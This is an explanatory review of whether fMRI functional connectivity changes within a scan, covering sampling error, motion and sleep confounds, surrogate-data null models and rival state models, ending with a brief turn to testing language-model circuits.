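Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen that occur when nearby neurons become more active. This measurement is called the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. The blood responds slowly, while mental processes unfold over tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Laumann, Snyder and Gratton explain in *Challenges in the measurement and interpretation of dynamic functional connectivity* (2024) that the part of the signal driven by neurons lies mostly below 0.2 hertz, so one full rise and fall usually takes at least five seconds.

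Functional connectivity is the statistical dependence between the signals of two brain areas, usually their correlation. For signals x and y measured at times t, it is

$$r_{xy} = \frac{\sum_t (x_t-\bar{x})(y_t-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (y_t-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The correlation between two brain areas' signals is 1 if the signals always rise and fall together and 0 if they have no linear relationship. A high correlation doesn't show that one area sends signals to the other, because a third area could drive both. In *Questions and controversies in the study of time-varying functional connectivity*, a review by researchers with opposing views, Lurie, Kessler and colleagues (2020) warn against mistaking functional connectivity for the causal interaction between neurons.

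Researchers often measure functional connectivity at rest, while volunteers lie in the scanner with no task. Lurie and colleagues describe how Biswal and others correlated the resting signal in the motor cortex, which controls movement, with signals from the rest of the brain. The areas that correlated with it were mostly the same ones that become active when people move. Spontaneous fluctuations in the resting signal therefore contain information about how the brain is organised.

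The usual static analysis calculates one correlation for each pair of areas over the whole scan, which typically lasts 5 to 10 minutes. With 333 areas, this gives 55,278 correlations.

### From sliding windows to "states"

A dynamic analysis looks for changes in that matrix during the scan. Laumann, Snyder and Gratton describe the standard procedure, citing 2014 work by Allen and colleagues. Researchers calculate the correlations within a window of 30 to 120 seconds, move the window along and repeat. A 10-minute scan with a 60-second window that moves two seconds at a time gives 271 matrices, but the scan has room for only 10 windows that don't overlap.

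Researchers then sort the matrices into groups with k-means. It starts with a chosen number of typical matrices, assigns each window to the most similar one, recalculates each typical matrix as the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Researchers call each group a "state" and treat a scan as a sequence of states, so they can count how often a person switches states or measure how long each state lasts. But as with clustered circuits, the groups alone are weak evidence that distinct states exist.

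The method is appealing because it might track thoughts as they come and go, or reveal signs of illness that a static average hides. Gonzalez-Castillo, Handwerker and colleagues (2014) opened a paper by stating that resting connectivity patterns "are not temporally stable" over a typical scan. According to Lurie and colleagues, researchers have since reported altered dynamics in autism, depression, schizophrenia, Parkinson's disease and several other conditions.

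Laumann, Snyder and Gratton surveyed 204 papers on dynamic connectivity from 2022 and the first half of 2023. Of these, 78.7% used sliding windows, and 81% measured patients, usually comparing them with healthy people. The median amount of data was 8 minutes per person.

### How a stable process gives changing correlations

The dispute depends on the difference between a changing measurement and a changing process. A process is stationary if its statistical properties stay the same over time, even if its measured values change. Laumann, Snyder and Gratton give the example of a frictionless pendulum, whose position changes constantly while every swing takes the same time. Someone would have to push the pendulum to make the process non-stationary.

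Correlations measured in short windows vary even if the true correlation is constant. A signal with no frequencies above 0.2 hertz contains at most about 24 independent values per minute. If the true correlation between two areas is 0.3, about 95% of one-minute windows would give estimates between roughly −0.1 and 0.6. An observer could easily mistake this variation for the areas connecting and disconnecting. The range is wider in real scans because most of the signal is slower than 0.2 hertz, which leaves fewer independent values.

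Laumann, Snyder and Gratton simulated pairs of realistic BOLD signals, 1,000 for each true correlation. With less than two minutes of data, the 95% ranges of the estimates for true correlations of 0.1 and 0.7 overlapped. The ranges for 0.1 and 0.3 separated only after about 50 minutes. Two estimates can differ significantly even when their ranges overlap a little, so requiring separate ranges is a strict standard. But 50 minutes is several times the length of a usual scan.

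Measuring how much connectivity varies takes even more data than measuring connectivity. A correlation depends on products of two measurements, but its variance over time depends on products of four, which gives it a larger sampling error for the same amount of data. Laumann, Snyder and Gratton report that sliding-window measures usually have a test-retest reliability below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means that differences between people are perfectly repeatable. They estimate that measuring static connectivity reliably takes 30 to 100 minutes or more of data per person.

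Combining many pairs of areas can reduce the error, so the figures for a single pair don't apply directly to clustering whole matrices. Laumann, Snyder and Gratton accept this, but in their experience reliable measures of dynamics can be hard to obtain even then.

### Testing real scans against a stable model

In *On the Stability of BOLD fMRI Correlations*, Laumann, Snyder and colleagues (2017) compared several sets of real scans with simulated data. The simulations had the same overall correlations and the same mix of slow and fast fluctuations as the real scans, but were generated by a process that never changed. One measure was kurtosis, which shows how often extreme values occur. It should be higher in a scan that mixes periods with different correlations than in data from a single stable process.

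Laumann and colleagues found that sampling variability largely explained the apparent changes in functional connectivity at rest. Head motion accounted for the largest part of the remainder, and shifts between sleep and wakefulness explained some of it. They concluded that, apart from these factors, a single correlation structure "may adequately describe" the resting brain. Their data also confirmed that a task can alter the correlations, so their conclusion applies only to the brain at rest.

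The comparison shows that fluctuating correlations alone don't establish a sequence of states, because a stable process also produces them. It can't rule out small real changes, because sampling error hides them as well as creating false ones. Laumann and colleagues also suggest that resting correlations mainly reflect processes that keep the brain's organisation stable over the long term. This is more speculative, because a stable correlation structure is compatible with that idea but doesn't show what the activity is for.

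Researchers who look for brief events instead of states face a similar difficulty. An event is a moment when two areas' signals are both unusually strong. Laumann, Snyder and Gratton cite findings that events are more common between areas with a higher static correlation, as one would expect even if connectivity never changed.

### Head motion and breathing

Head movements of less than a millimetre can distort the signal in many areas at once. Suppose two areas have unrelated signals within a window, each with a variance of 1, and a movement adds the same disturbance to both, also with a variance of 1. Their correlation in that window rises from 0 to 0.5. A brief movement has little effect on a correlation measured over 10 minutes but can largely determine one measured over 60 seconds.

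Breathing causes similar problems, because it changes the level of carbon dioxide in the blood, which affects the BOLD signal throughout the brain. Motion and breathing also differ between the groups researchers compare. Children move more than adults, and many groups of psychiatric patients move more than healthy volunteers. An apparent difference in brain dynamics between patients and controls could therefore result from how much they moved in the scanner.

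Researchers can reduce the problem by discarding the images taken during movement and subtracting signals shared across the brain. Laumann, Snyder and Gratton say this combination works best for static connectivity, but only 32% of the papers in their survey discarded images. Discarding images also leaves less data in windows that are already short.

### Drowsiness and sleep

Sleep is a different kind of confound, because connectivity really does change when people fall asleep, but researchers can mistake that change for a change in thought or a symptom of illness. Laumann, Snyder and Gratton cite a study that used fMRI to identify sleep and found that a third of supposedly awake volunteers entered the first stage of sleep within three minutes if their eyes were closed. In their survey, 46% of studies scanned people with closed eyes, and another 29% didn't report whether eyes were open or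 closed. Only 8% monitored how awake the volunteers were.

Changes in wakefulness also provide some of the best evidence that dynamic methods can detect real changes in connectivity. Damaraju (2020) describes earlier work that simultaneously recorded fMRI and EEG, which measures the brain's electrical activity. EEG does not depend on blood flow, yet the connectivity states from sliding windows had distinct electrical signatures even while people were awake. This would be hard to explain if the states were only sampling error. However, the states tracked people's alertness, which reveals much less than tracking their thoughts would.

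The physical and neural causes are also hard to separate. Drowsiness changes a person's breathing, heart rate and movement, and each of these affects the BOLD signal. Removing the signal shared by the whole brain effectively reduces differences between drowsy and alert periods, but it can remove neural activity along with the effects of breathing.

### Persons, tasks and days

The change in connectivity between tasks gives a rough idea of how much change to expect between thoughts. In *Functional Brain Networks Are Dominated by Stable Group and Individual Factors*, Gratton, Laumann and colleagues (2018) scanned ten people on ten days each and excluded one who moved too much. Each day, the volunteers rested and did four tasks involving movement, memory, word meaning and judging visual patterns. The researchers calculated connectivity between 333 areas for each person and task, pooling five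 days at a time to get reliable estimates.

They then measured how similar these matrices were by correlating them with one another. They averaged the results on a transformed scale called z, which the last column converts back into ordinary correlations:

| What two matrices have in common | Average similarity (z) | As a correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Different person, task and days | 0.56 | 0.51 |
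| Same task, different people | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Same person | 1.08 | 0.79 |
| Same person and days | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| Same person and task | 1.34 | 0.87 |

Much of the connectivity pattern is common to everyone, and a person's identity adds almost as much. The task adds little when we compare different people, but within one person it adds 0.26, half as much as identity. Tasks therefore change connectivity, mostly in ways that differ from person to person. An analysis that looks only for effects common to all volunteers would miss most of these changes.

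Gratton and colleagues attribute 35–40% of the total similarity to the common pattern and about the same to the individual. In their 2024 summary of this work, Laumann, Snyder and Gratton attribute at least 50% of the variance to stable differences between people, about 10% to each person's own response to tasks, and about 5% each to common task effects and to the day. The first percentages are shares of similarity and the second are shares of variance, so they aren't directly comparable. A pattern that everyone has makes connectivity matrices more similar but adds nothing to the variance between them.

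Newer studies support the main result. *Idiosyncrasy and generalizability of contraceptive- and hormone-related functional connectomes* (2025) reports that the common pattern and the individual contributed about equally in two other datasets, both of women aged 23 to 31. In *Minimal Variation in Functional Connectivity in Relation to Daily Affect* (2024), daily mood explained less than 3% of the variance or none. Lee, Dworetsky and colleagues extend the finding to much longer periods in *Functional brain organization is stable within individuals across years*.

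However, small effects can be detected. *Longitudinal single-subject neuroimaging study reveals effects of daily environmental, physiological, and lifestyle factors on functional brain connectivity* (2024) followed one person through 30 sessions and linked daily factors to subtle changes in connectivity. The effects varied with the task and with how much time had passed.

None of these comparisons directly measures change from one moment to the next. Gratton and colleagues pooled data over several days, so any fluctuation lasting a minute would have averaged out. Laumann, Snyder and Gratton argue that spontaneous thoughts are unlikely to alter connectivity more than a deliberate task does. This is reasonable, but it only limits how large the changes are likely to be, so smaller ones could still occur.

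### Linking connectivity to thought

To show that connectivity changes with people's thoughts, researchers need an independent record of what those people are thinking. Laumann, Snyder and Gratton discuss a study that used resting scans to predict, with modest accuracy, whether a person's thoughts were about themselves and whether they were pleasant. But the predictions were based on the level of activity in each area, not the correlations between areas. Activity can change within seconds, and measuring it takes much less data than measuring correlations.

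In other studies, people report after a scan what they had been thinking about. Their reports correlate modestly with static connectivity, and the highest correlation in one study was 0.28. These studies compare different people, so they can't distinguish the effect of a sad memory during the scan from a lasting tendency to dwell on sad memories.

Films provide better evidence because everyone sees the same events at the same time. *Temporal fluctuations in the brain's modular architecture during movie-watching* reports changes in network organisation that were synchronised across viewers and linked to features of the film. Sampling error can't easily explain this synchrony because it should differ between viewers.

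A film can also make connectivity appear to change when it hasn't. If a loud scene activates two areas, their signals rise together even if the areas interact no differently than before. Laumann, Snyder and Gratton say that researchers must remove such responses before they measure how a task affects connectivity. A frightening scene could also create a false appearance of change by altering everyone's breathing at once. Even a clear result for films would not establish that similar changes occur at rest.

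### Does a useful description have to be a real change?

In November 2024, the journal *Imaging Neuroscience* published three pieces with opposing positions, including one by Laumann, Snyder and Gratton. In *Dynamic functional connectivity*, Vidaurre (2024) argues that changing connectivity is a statistical measure that researchers invented, not a mechanism in the brain. Vidaurre therefore sees little sense in asking whether the measure is true, and thinks researchers should judge it by whether it helps answer their question.

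Vidaurre illustrates this with a model that generates signals for several brain areas:

$$x_t \sim \mathcal{N}(x_{t-1}A,\; \Sigma_k)$$

Each new set of signals, xₜ, depends on the previous one through a fixed matrix A, plus random variation. The covariance matrix Σₖ determines which areas tend to vary together, and it can switch between several patterns during a scan. One researcher might fit only A, as if the process never changed, while another might fit only the switching patterns. Both would learn something about the data, but neither would recover the true values, because each simpler model leaves out part of the process.

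We can test whether Σ changes by fitting the full model to real scans. In Vidaurre's view, a positive result is evidence of changing connectivity only if we assume that model. Nobody has a realistic model of how the brain generates fMRI data, so no such test can settle the question in general. We can still ask which description is more useful. Vidaurre's examples include models that divide a scan into a sequence of hidden states. Researchers have used these models to compare how people watch a film with how they later remember it, and to describe the stages of sleep in more detail.

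Vidaurre also argues that changes in connectivity within a scan can matter even if they are small. In genetics, the largest patterns of variation in a population usually reflect ancestry, while a disease may depend on much smaller ones. Similarly, small changes within a scan could predict some behaviour better than the large, stable differences between people. Vidaurre cites studies from 2019 and 2021 to support this, and Lurie and colleagues also report that dynamic measures sometimes track individual differences more closely than static ones. However, Laumann, Snyder and Gratton cite a more recent paper in which dynamic measures added only slightly to what static connectivity provided.

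Prediction is a fair test of a statistical description, but it doesn't show why the prediction works. If people with depression sleep badly and become drowsy in the scanner, a dynamic measure could identify them correctly without showing how depression affects their thoughts. Vidaurre treats sampling error as a flaw in particular methods that better techniques can fix. That may be right in principle, but nearly four fifths of recent studies use a method with this flaw.

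### When a stable model can produce the same features

Van De Ville and Liégeois (2024), in *Dynamic functional connectivity to tile the spatiotemporal mosaic of brain states*, accept that a sufficiently strong stationary model can reproduce many of the dynamic features found at rest, but they deny that this makes the features meaningless. By analogy, a modern robotic hand can make all the movements of a human hand, so a recording of a person's grasp would not stand out from the robot's recordings, even though the person was grasping something.

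Ten rolls of a fair die can include four sixes, and someone who bet on six wins more often in that run, even though the die hasn't changed. Likewise, two brain areas may be strongly correlated for a minute because their activity happened to coincide, while the rules governing that activity stayed the same. That minute could still matter for the person's attention or alertness, but we can't infer from the correlation that the areas had switched to a new way of interacting.

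Van De Ville and Liégeois therefore want researchers to check whether a measure is reliable and free of artefacts, not only whether it differs from a stationary model. They recommend testing measures with films, because a good measure should respond to the same events in different viewers.

Van De Ville and Liégeois also point to a measure that does exceed what stationary models produce. It works backwards from the BOLD signal to estimate when the underlying activity suddenly rose or fell. Large jumps were far more common in real scans than in artificial data with the same correlations across areas and over time. But they acknowledge that a different artificial dataset, built from random blocks of activity blurred by the blood's slow response, would remove the difference. The jumps suggest that activity starts and stops abruptly, which needn't involve any change in connectivity.

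### Where the two sides still differ

Both sides now accept that tasks and sleep alter connectivity, and that connectivity measured over short windows varies by chance. They disagree about how to treat the remaining variation at rest. Laumann, Snyder and Gratton want to know whether the process in the brain has changed, and they expect connectivity to reveal more about alertness or mood over minutes than about passing thoughts. Vidaurre is willing to use a description of changing connectivity without settling that question. Van De Ville and Liégeois think that even a stationary process can pass through meaningful brain states.

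The disagreement affects how researchers would test a claim such as "people with depression switch between brain states more often". Laumann, Snyder and Gratton would first ask whether the groups differ in static connectivity, then whether there was enough data and whether motion or sleepiness could explain the result. They suggest scanning the same people repeatedly in different moods, because a comparison between groups can't separate a passing state from a lasting trait. If Vidaurre's small within-scan changes are useful for studying depression, they should also differ between one person's good and bad days, once researchers account for how awake the person was.

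## How do null models test for a change of state?

To tell whether connectivity changed during a scan, researchers need to know how much it would appear to change even if it had stayed the same. They estimate this with a null model, which generates artificial data that have constant connectivity but otherwise resemble the scan.

### States from a constant correlation

Suppose the signals from two brain areas contain no frequencies above 0.1 hertz, so a 60-second window holds about 12 independent values. Suppose also that the true correlation between the areas is always 0.3. To find how far the measured correlation r strays from it, statisticians use Fisher's transform:

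$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

On this scale, the sampling error is close to a normal distribution with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). With 12 values, the standard error is 1/3. A correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.31, and 95% of windows have values within 0.65 of that. In ordinary correlations, the range is −0.33 to 0.75. About one window in six has a negative correlation, and one in eight has a correlation above 0.6.

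Sorting these windows into two groups with k-means will produce two "states" with average correlations of roughly 0.05 and 0.5. The states will also seem to last for a while, because 60-second windows that start two seconds apart share 58 seconds of data and so have similar correlations. Lurie and colleagues point out that this overlap makes changes in connectivity look artificially smooth.

If researchers draw a 95% confidence interval around each window's correlation, about 5% of the intervals will exclude the whole-scan value even if nothing changes. In a 10-minute scan with 271 windows, that is about 14 windows. Hindriks, Adhikari and colleagues (2016) explain in *Can sliding-window correlations reveal dynamic functional connectivity in resting-state fMRI?* that researchers can interpret the count only if they know what it would be with a constant correlation.

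### Testing against surrogate data

For most measures of changing connectivity, no formula gives the values to expect when the correlation is constant. Researchers therefore estimate them from artificial scans, called surrogate data:

1. Choose a statistic that should be larger if connectivity changes, such as the standard deviation of the windowed correlations.
2. Calculate it for the real scan.
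3. Generate many surrogates of the same length in which connectivity does not change.
4. Calculate the statistic for each surrogate, using the same windows.
5. Reject the null hypothesis if the real value is more extreme than nearly all the surrogate values.

Hindriks and colleagues generated one of their simulated scans with a constant correlation. Its windowed correlations still ranged from negative to positive, with a standard deviation of 0.24. This was well within the range of the surrogates, so the test correctly found no evidence of change.

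A test doesn't need many surrogates. Prichard and Theiler (1994) used 39 in *Generating surrogate data for time series with several simultaneously measured variables*. If the null hypothesis is true, the real value is equally likely to have any rank among the 40 values, so it has a 2 in 40 chance, or 5%, of being the highest or the lowest.

Researchers have also tried a statistic that adds up how far and for how long the windowed correlation departs from its median. Laumann and colleagues used another statistic, kurtosis, in their 2017 study of resting scans.

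The surrogates are harder to choose, because they must lack changing connectivity but keep everything else that affects the statistic. Laumann, Snyder and Gratton say that surrogates should match the real data in their overall correlations, their mix of slow and fast fluctuations, and their dependence on earlier values.

### Phase randomisation

Any recording can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Each wave has an amplitude, A, and a phase, φ, which determines when it peaks. Phase randomisation keeps the amplitudes and shifts the phases. Prichard and Theiler extended it to several signals by adding the same random phase, θ, to every signal at a given frequency. For brain area j, the surrogate is

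$$\tilde{x}_j(t) = \sum_f A_j(f)\cos\big(2\pi f t + \phi_j(f) + \theta(f)\big)$$

Suppose two areas each contain a wave that repeats every 20 seconds, and the first area's wave peaks two seconds before the second's. Adding a random phase of 90 degrees moves both waves by five seconds, so their peaks are still two seconds apart. Because this holds at every frequency, the surrogate has the same correlation between the areas as the real scan at every time lag, if the end of the recording is treated as joined to the beginning. Each area also keeps its mix of slow and fast fluctuations.

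The method shifts different frequencies independently, which destroys their timing relative to one another. A sudden burst of activity needs many waves to peak together, and after the shifts they do so only by chance. The shifts also break up any minute in which the areas were unusually strongly correlated, although other such minutes can arise by chance.

Phase randomisation also gives the values a nearly normal (Gaussian) distribution. *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (2015) describes a variant that avoids this by replacing each surrogate value with the real value of the same rank. The replacement disturbs the mix of frequencies, so researchers usually have to repeat both steps until the result settles.

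The random phases must be the same for all areas. Hindriks and colleagues criticise earlier studies that randomised each area separately or paired signals from different scans. Both procedures remove the average correlation, so they test whether connectivity is constant and equal to zero. With 12 independent values, windowed correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.30 if the true correlation is 0, but only about 0.15 if it is 0.7. The test can therefore miss real changes in a strongly connected pair, because its correlation could vary more than a constant connection would produce and still vary no more than the uncorrelated surrogates.

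### Autoregressive surrogates

An autoregressive model predicts the signals at each moment from their own recent past:

$$x_t = \sum_{l=1}^{p} A_l\, x_{t-l} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here x is the list of signals from all areas, the matrices A give how strongly each area's past influences every area's present, and ε is random noise. The order, p, is the number of earlier time points the model uses. To make a surrogate, researchers fit the matrices to the real scan. Then, as *The backbone network of dynamic functional connectivity* describes, they take p successive time points from the scan as starting values and apply the equation repeatedly with new noise.

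If the model fits well, the surrogates approximately reproduce the correlations within and between areas over short lags. But their matrices and noise follow the same rule throughout, and the past affects them only through a weighted sum.

A model whose order is too low misses part of the signal's ordinary behaviour. In *System identification and surrogate data analyses imply approximate Gaussianity and non-stationarity*, Matsui, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a model of order 1 left strong dependence between successive prediction errors in resting scans. They needed order 10, which covers 7.2 seconds at their scanning rate.

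High-order models are hard to fit because the number of coefficients is the order, p, times the square of the number of areas. With 100 areas and an order of 5, a model has 50,000 coefficients. A model of two areas with the same order has only 20, so some researchers fit each pair separately. *Brain network integration dynamics are associated with loss and recovery of consciousness*, a study of anaesthesia, used pairwise fits because fitting all areas together was computationally infeasible.

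*Interpreting Temporal Fluctuations in Resting-State Functional Connectivity MRI* (Liégeois, Laumann and colleagues, 2017) showed that pairwise models produce more false positives than phase randomisation or a model of all areas together. One likely reason is that a model of two areas has only a few coefficients to capture the influence of all the others, so the surrogates can differ from the real scan even if connectivity never changed.

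### Simulations matched in covariance and spectrum

The spectrum of a signal is the strength of its fluctuations at each frequency. Laumann and colleagues' 2017 simulations matched the spectrum and covariance of real scans. Miller, Abrol and colleagues (2018), in *Resting-State fMRI Dynamics and Null Models*, describe how to build them. Researchers generate independent random noise for each area, filter it to have the average spectrum of the real data, and mix the resulting signals to give them the real covariances. For two areas with a correlation of 0.3, the mixing could be

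$$x_1 = w_1, \qquad x_2 = 0.3\,w_1 + 0.95\,w_2$$

where w₁ and w₂ are the filtered noise signals. The mixing uses the same weights at every moment, so it can't reproduce one area regularly following another after a delay. Because all the noise has the average spectrum, the simulations also lose differences in spectrum between areas.

| Null model | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
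| Phase randomisation, same phases for all areas | Each area's spectrum; correlations at every lag | Timing between frequencies; non-Gaussian values |
| Phase randomisation, separate phases | Each area's spectrum | Correlations between areas, as well as the above |
| Autoregressive model with Gaussian noise | Correlations over short lags, approximately | Changes in the rules; nonlinear effects; non-Gaussian values |
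| Simulation matched in covariance and spectrum | Average spectrum; correlations at the same moment | Delays between areas; differences in spectrum; non-Gaussian values |

### What does a rejection mean?

Phase-randomised surrogates, like the usual autoregressive ones, are stationary, linear and Gaussian. A real scan can therefore differ from them by lacking any one of these properties. Liégeois and colleagues stress that rejecting the null hypothesis does not establish that the scan is non-stationary, let alone that the brain switched between states. A process with fixed rules and occasional very large random inputs would also lead to rejection.

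Researchers still sometimes treat the test as a way to decide whether connectivity is constant or changing. In *Revealing brain network dynamics during the emotional state of suspense using TDA*, Olave, Perea and Gómez (2025) analysed scans of 492 people watching a shortened Alfred Hitchcock television drama. They averaged the windowed correlations across viewers and compared them with suspense ratings from 22 other people. The connection between two networks involved in detecting important events and controlling attention rose with suspense (correlation 0.44). Phase-randomised scans did not show this pattern, so Olave and colleagues concluded that the connectivity had really changed.

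The result is good evidence that something in the scans followed the film. But the surrogates removed more than changes in connectivity. If each viewer's scan received its own random phases, as the description of the method suggests, they also lost the viewers' shared reactions to each scene. The test therefore can't show whether suspense changed how the two networks interact or the scenes simply activated both.

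Researchers can find out which property a scan lacks by restoring the properties one at a time. Matsui and colleagues did this for two analyses that reliably distinguish resting scans from phase-randomised ones. One links similar moments of a scan into a graph, and the other, which Van De Ville and Liégeois discuss, measures sudden jumps in activity. Matsui and colleagues fitted an autoregressive model to each scan and reused its prediction errors as the noise for new surrogates.

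Matsui and colleagues first shuffled these errors one time point at a time, which kept any non-Gaussian values but lost their order. Both analyses still found differences between the surrogates and the real scans. The errors were also nearly Gaussian within a single scan, with no significant departure in 382 of 412 scans. Next, they shuffled the errors in blocks, keeping the order within each block. With blocks of at least 72 seconds, neither analysis found a significant difference. They conclude that the scans are non-stationary, with changes that last for roughly 70 seconds.

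This is more informative than a single rejection, but long blocks preserve almost everything about the scan, including any nonlinear effects on the noise within each block. A surrogate made from one block as long as the scan would have the original errors in their original order. The shortest blocks that worked for both analyses divided each scan into about ten pieces. The changes also don't necessarily reflect thought, because the strength of the prediction errors was correlated with heart rate and breathing, and more strongly with head motion, despite extensive efforts to remove motion effects.

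### A process can switch and still be stationary

A hidden Markov model treats a scan as a sequence of unobserved states. Each state has its own pattern of activity and connectivity. At each step, the process stays in its current state or moves to another with a fixed probability. Researchers fit the patterns and probabilities, then estimate which state was active at each moment.

Suppose there are two states, with a correlation of 0.6 between two areas in state A and 0 in state B. The scanner takes an image every two seconds, and the process has a 5% chance of switching at each image. A visit to a state lasts 40 seconds on average, and a 10-minute scan contains about 15 switches. In general, the long-run share of time in state A is

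$$\pi_A = \frac{p_{B \to A}}{p_{A \to B} + p_{B \to A}}$$

which is one half here. If the process has been running for a long time, each state is equally likely at the first image, the hundredth and every other. If the signals have the same mean and variance in both states, their expected correlation at every image is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3. The probabilities of any sequence of values are also the same whenever we start watching. The process is therefore stationary, although its connectivity keeps switching.

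Liégeois and colleagues resolve this apparent contradiction by explaining that stationarity describes a process across all the scans it could produce, whereas researchers measure connectivity over time within one scan. Miller and colleagues give a simpler example, a signal whose beginning, middle and end have clearly different averages and speeds. If each recording starts at a random point in this signal and wraps around at the end, the process is stationary, yet every recording contains distinct periods.

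Even proof that resting connectivity is stationary would not rule out brain states, because a process that switches between states can be stationary. It would be non-stationary if the switching probabilities changed during the scan, for instance because the person became drowsy.

Unlike a phase-randomised surrogate, the two-state process isn't Gaussian. If both signals have a variance of 1, the difference between them has a variance of 0.8 in state A and 2 in state B. Mixing the two states gives this difference a kurtosis of 3.55, compared with 3 for a Gaussian signal. A test could therefore reject the surrogates because of real switching, even though the process is stationary.

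But kurtosis estimated from a 10-minute scan with 120 independent values has a standard error of about 0.45, so a value of 3.55 could easily arise by chance. When Liégeois and colleagues tested scans from the Human Connectome Project, a large public dataset, they could not reject the stationary, linear and Gaussian null hypothesis for most participants. A test can also fail to reject a false hypothesis for lack of data, so this result doesn't establish that the null hypothesis is true.

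### How often would the test detect a real change?

A test's power is the probability that it detects a change of a given size. Hindriks and colleagues measured power by simulating scans in which the true correlation fluctuated around zero. Each simulated scan lasted 10 minutes, with an image every two seconds, and they computed correlations over 40-second windows. When the true correlation was constant, the standard deviation of the windowed correlations exceeded 0.27 in 5% of scans, so they used 0.27 as the threshold for detecting a change.

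When the true correlation fluctuated over about two minutes with a standard deviation of 0.5, the test detected the change in 69% of scans. That is a very large fluctuation, since correlations can only range from −1 to 1. When the standard deviation was 0.1, the test detected the change in less than 10% of scans, barely more than the 5% it would flag if nothing changed.

Real scans may give even less power. Hindriks and colleagues assumed that successive images were independent, which gives 301 independent values in 10 minutes, but a signal limited to 0.1 hertz has only about 120. They then tested scans of anaesthetised macaques and resting people, and found no evidence of changing connectivity in any individual session.

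However, averaging the measure over sessions or people increased the test's power considerably, and most connections then appeared to change. If real changes raise the statistic by 0.2 standard deviations in each scan, the increase is too small to detect in a single scan. Averaging over 100 scans reduces the random error tenfold, so the same increase is then two standard deviations of the average.

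Averaging also makes other small differences from the surrogates easier to detect, so it doesn't solve the problem of interpretation. If head motion or non-Gaussian values raise the statistic slightly in every scan, a test with a large enough sample will reject the null hypothesis for that reason. The changes in the macaques occurred under general anaesthesia, so changes of this kind don't require conscious thought.

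### Does the null model match the hypothesis?

Miller and colleagues object that Laumann and colleagues' 2017 simulations are a poor null model for meaningful brain activity. An awake person's attention, emotions and thoughts shift continually, so real scans presumably contain traces of these shifts. A simulation that closely imitates real scans will contain similar fluctuations, so it can't represent a brain without them, even if the process that generated it is stationary.

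Simulations also tested whether kurtosis detects changes in connectivity. Each of several conditions had 1,000 simulated people, with 47 brain networks and 158 time points per person. In one condition, the networks were strongly connected during a middle period and weakly connected before and after. The kurtosis test rejected the stationary Gaussian null for only 5.3% of these people, about the rate expected by chance. In another condition, connectivity never changed, but between 3 and 15 of the networks had a single brief spike. The test rejected the null for 93% of these people.

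This is a serious problem for using kurtosis to detect changes in connectivity. A spike is more typical of head motion or scanner noise than of a change in thought. Both ordinary and high kurtosis values are therefore weak evidence about whether connectivity changed.

The states that researchers identify by clustering have a similar weakness. Miller and colleagues clustered windowed correlations from real scans, from stationary simulations, and from simulations in which some networks became faster and stronger during a middle period while others became slower and weaker. All three gave similar states, and people spent similar proportions of time in each state. The states seemed to depend mainly on the average spectrum and covariance, which all three had in common. A person who spent 65% of a scan in one of the states would have been significantly unusual under both the stationary and the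 non-stationary simulations, so the same observation would count against both hypotheses.

Miller and colleagues propose a different statistic, which compares the mix of frequencies at different moments. Simulations with changing frequencies scored as more dynamic than the stationary ones. But the stationary simulations with spikes scored as more dynamic than real scans, so the statistic still has the problem with kurtosis. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that it needs more development.

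Miller and colleagues' objection to the simulations themselves is less decisive, because it partly changes the question. Laumann and colleagues asked whether the rules governing the signals changed during a scan, and stationary simulations are relevant to that. Miller and colleagues ask whether the fluctuations reflect mental activity. They think such activity is almost always present, which would leave no realistic scan to serve as a null. They therefore recommend narrower hypotheses about a particular mental event and a particular feature of the signal, so that researchers can build data without the event.

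### Two rival descriptions of the same scan

Researchers can also fit an autoregressive model and a hidden Markov model to the same scan and compare how well they describe it, rather than only trying to reject a null model. The two models differ in how they explain a minute of strong correlation between two areas. In the autoregressive model, random inputs happened to push both areas in the same direction, and fixed connections carried the effects forward. If an area keeps 80% of its activity from one image to the next, about half of a push remains after three images, or six seconds. In the hidden Markov model, the process entered a state with a higher correlation.

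The two explanations are easiest to tell apart when states last a long time. If visits to states A and B lasted 10 minutes, most five-minute windows would give correlations near 0.6 or near 0. In an autoregressive model with an average correlation of 0.3, the correlations in all windows would approach 0.3 as the windows got longer. A 40-second visit contains too little data to distinguish the two explanations easily.

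Liégeois and colleagues found that autoregressive models explained the fluctuations in connectivity significantly better than a popular model with discrete states, and also better than models that contain only the average correlations. An autoregressive model includes the effect of each area's past on the others, so it describes more than static connectivity. Failing to reject it therefore does not mean that the average correlations are enough to explain the scan.

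Liégeois and colleagues take the comparison to suggest that resting fMRI does not contain discrete states. The comparison is better evidence against the particular model they tested than against states in general. That model treats successive images within a state as independent, so it can represent the slowness of the BOLD signal only by switching states and may fit poorly even if states exist.

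A model with more parameters can also fit a scan better simply by matching the scan's noise. For 50 areas, an autoregressive model of order 1 has 3,775 parameters, made up of 2,500 coefficients and 1,275 numbers for the covariance of its noise. A hidden Markov model with eight states has about 10,700, because it needs eight covariance matrices, eight sets of averages and the switching probabilities. Researchers therefore have to penalise the extra parameters or test both models on data not used for fitting.

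A model can also combine the two, as in Vidaurre's example of a fixed matrix with several switching noise patterns. Matsui and colleagues reach a similar description from their surrogates. In their account, the influence of each area's past on the other areas stays fixed during a scan, while the random inputs that drive the system vary with the person's arousal.

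## How could those tests be applied to circuits?

A null model for circuits would serve the same purpose as one for brain scans. It would generate artificial circuits that all come from a single mechanism but otherwise resemble the real ones. Researchers would have to build it differently, though, because randomness arises differently in the two kinds of data.

### How circuits differ from functional connectivity

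Unlike a brain, whose activity never repeats exactly, a language model produces the same activations every time it runs on the same prompt, apart from tiny rounding differences. Researchers also know all of the model's weights and can overwrite any activation and measure the effect. Patching therefore measures an edge's causal effect, whereas functional connectivity is only a correlation.

Circuits still vary by chance because the search depends on which prompts researchers happened to sample and how they set the method's cut-offs. Repeating a search on the same prompts can hide this variation. ACC++, the method Franco and colleagues used to trace IOI sentences, follows fixed steps, so it should return the same circuit each time for the same sentence, but another sentence of the same kind might give a different one. Researchers can test more sentences easily, since a program can write a thousand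 in seconds, whereas measuring a single brain correlation reliably can take 50 minutes of scanning.

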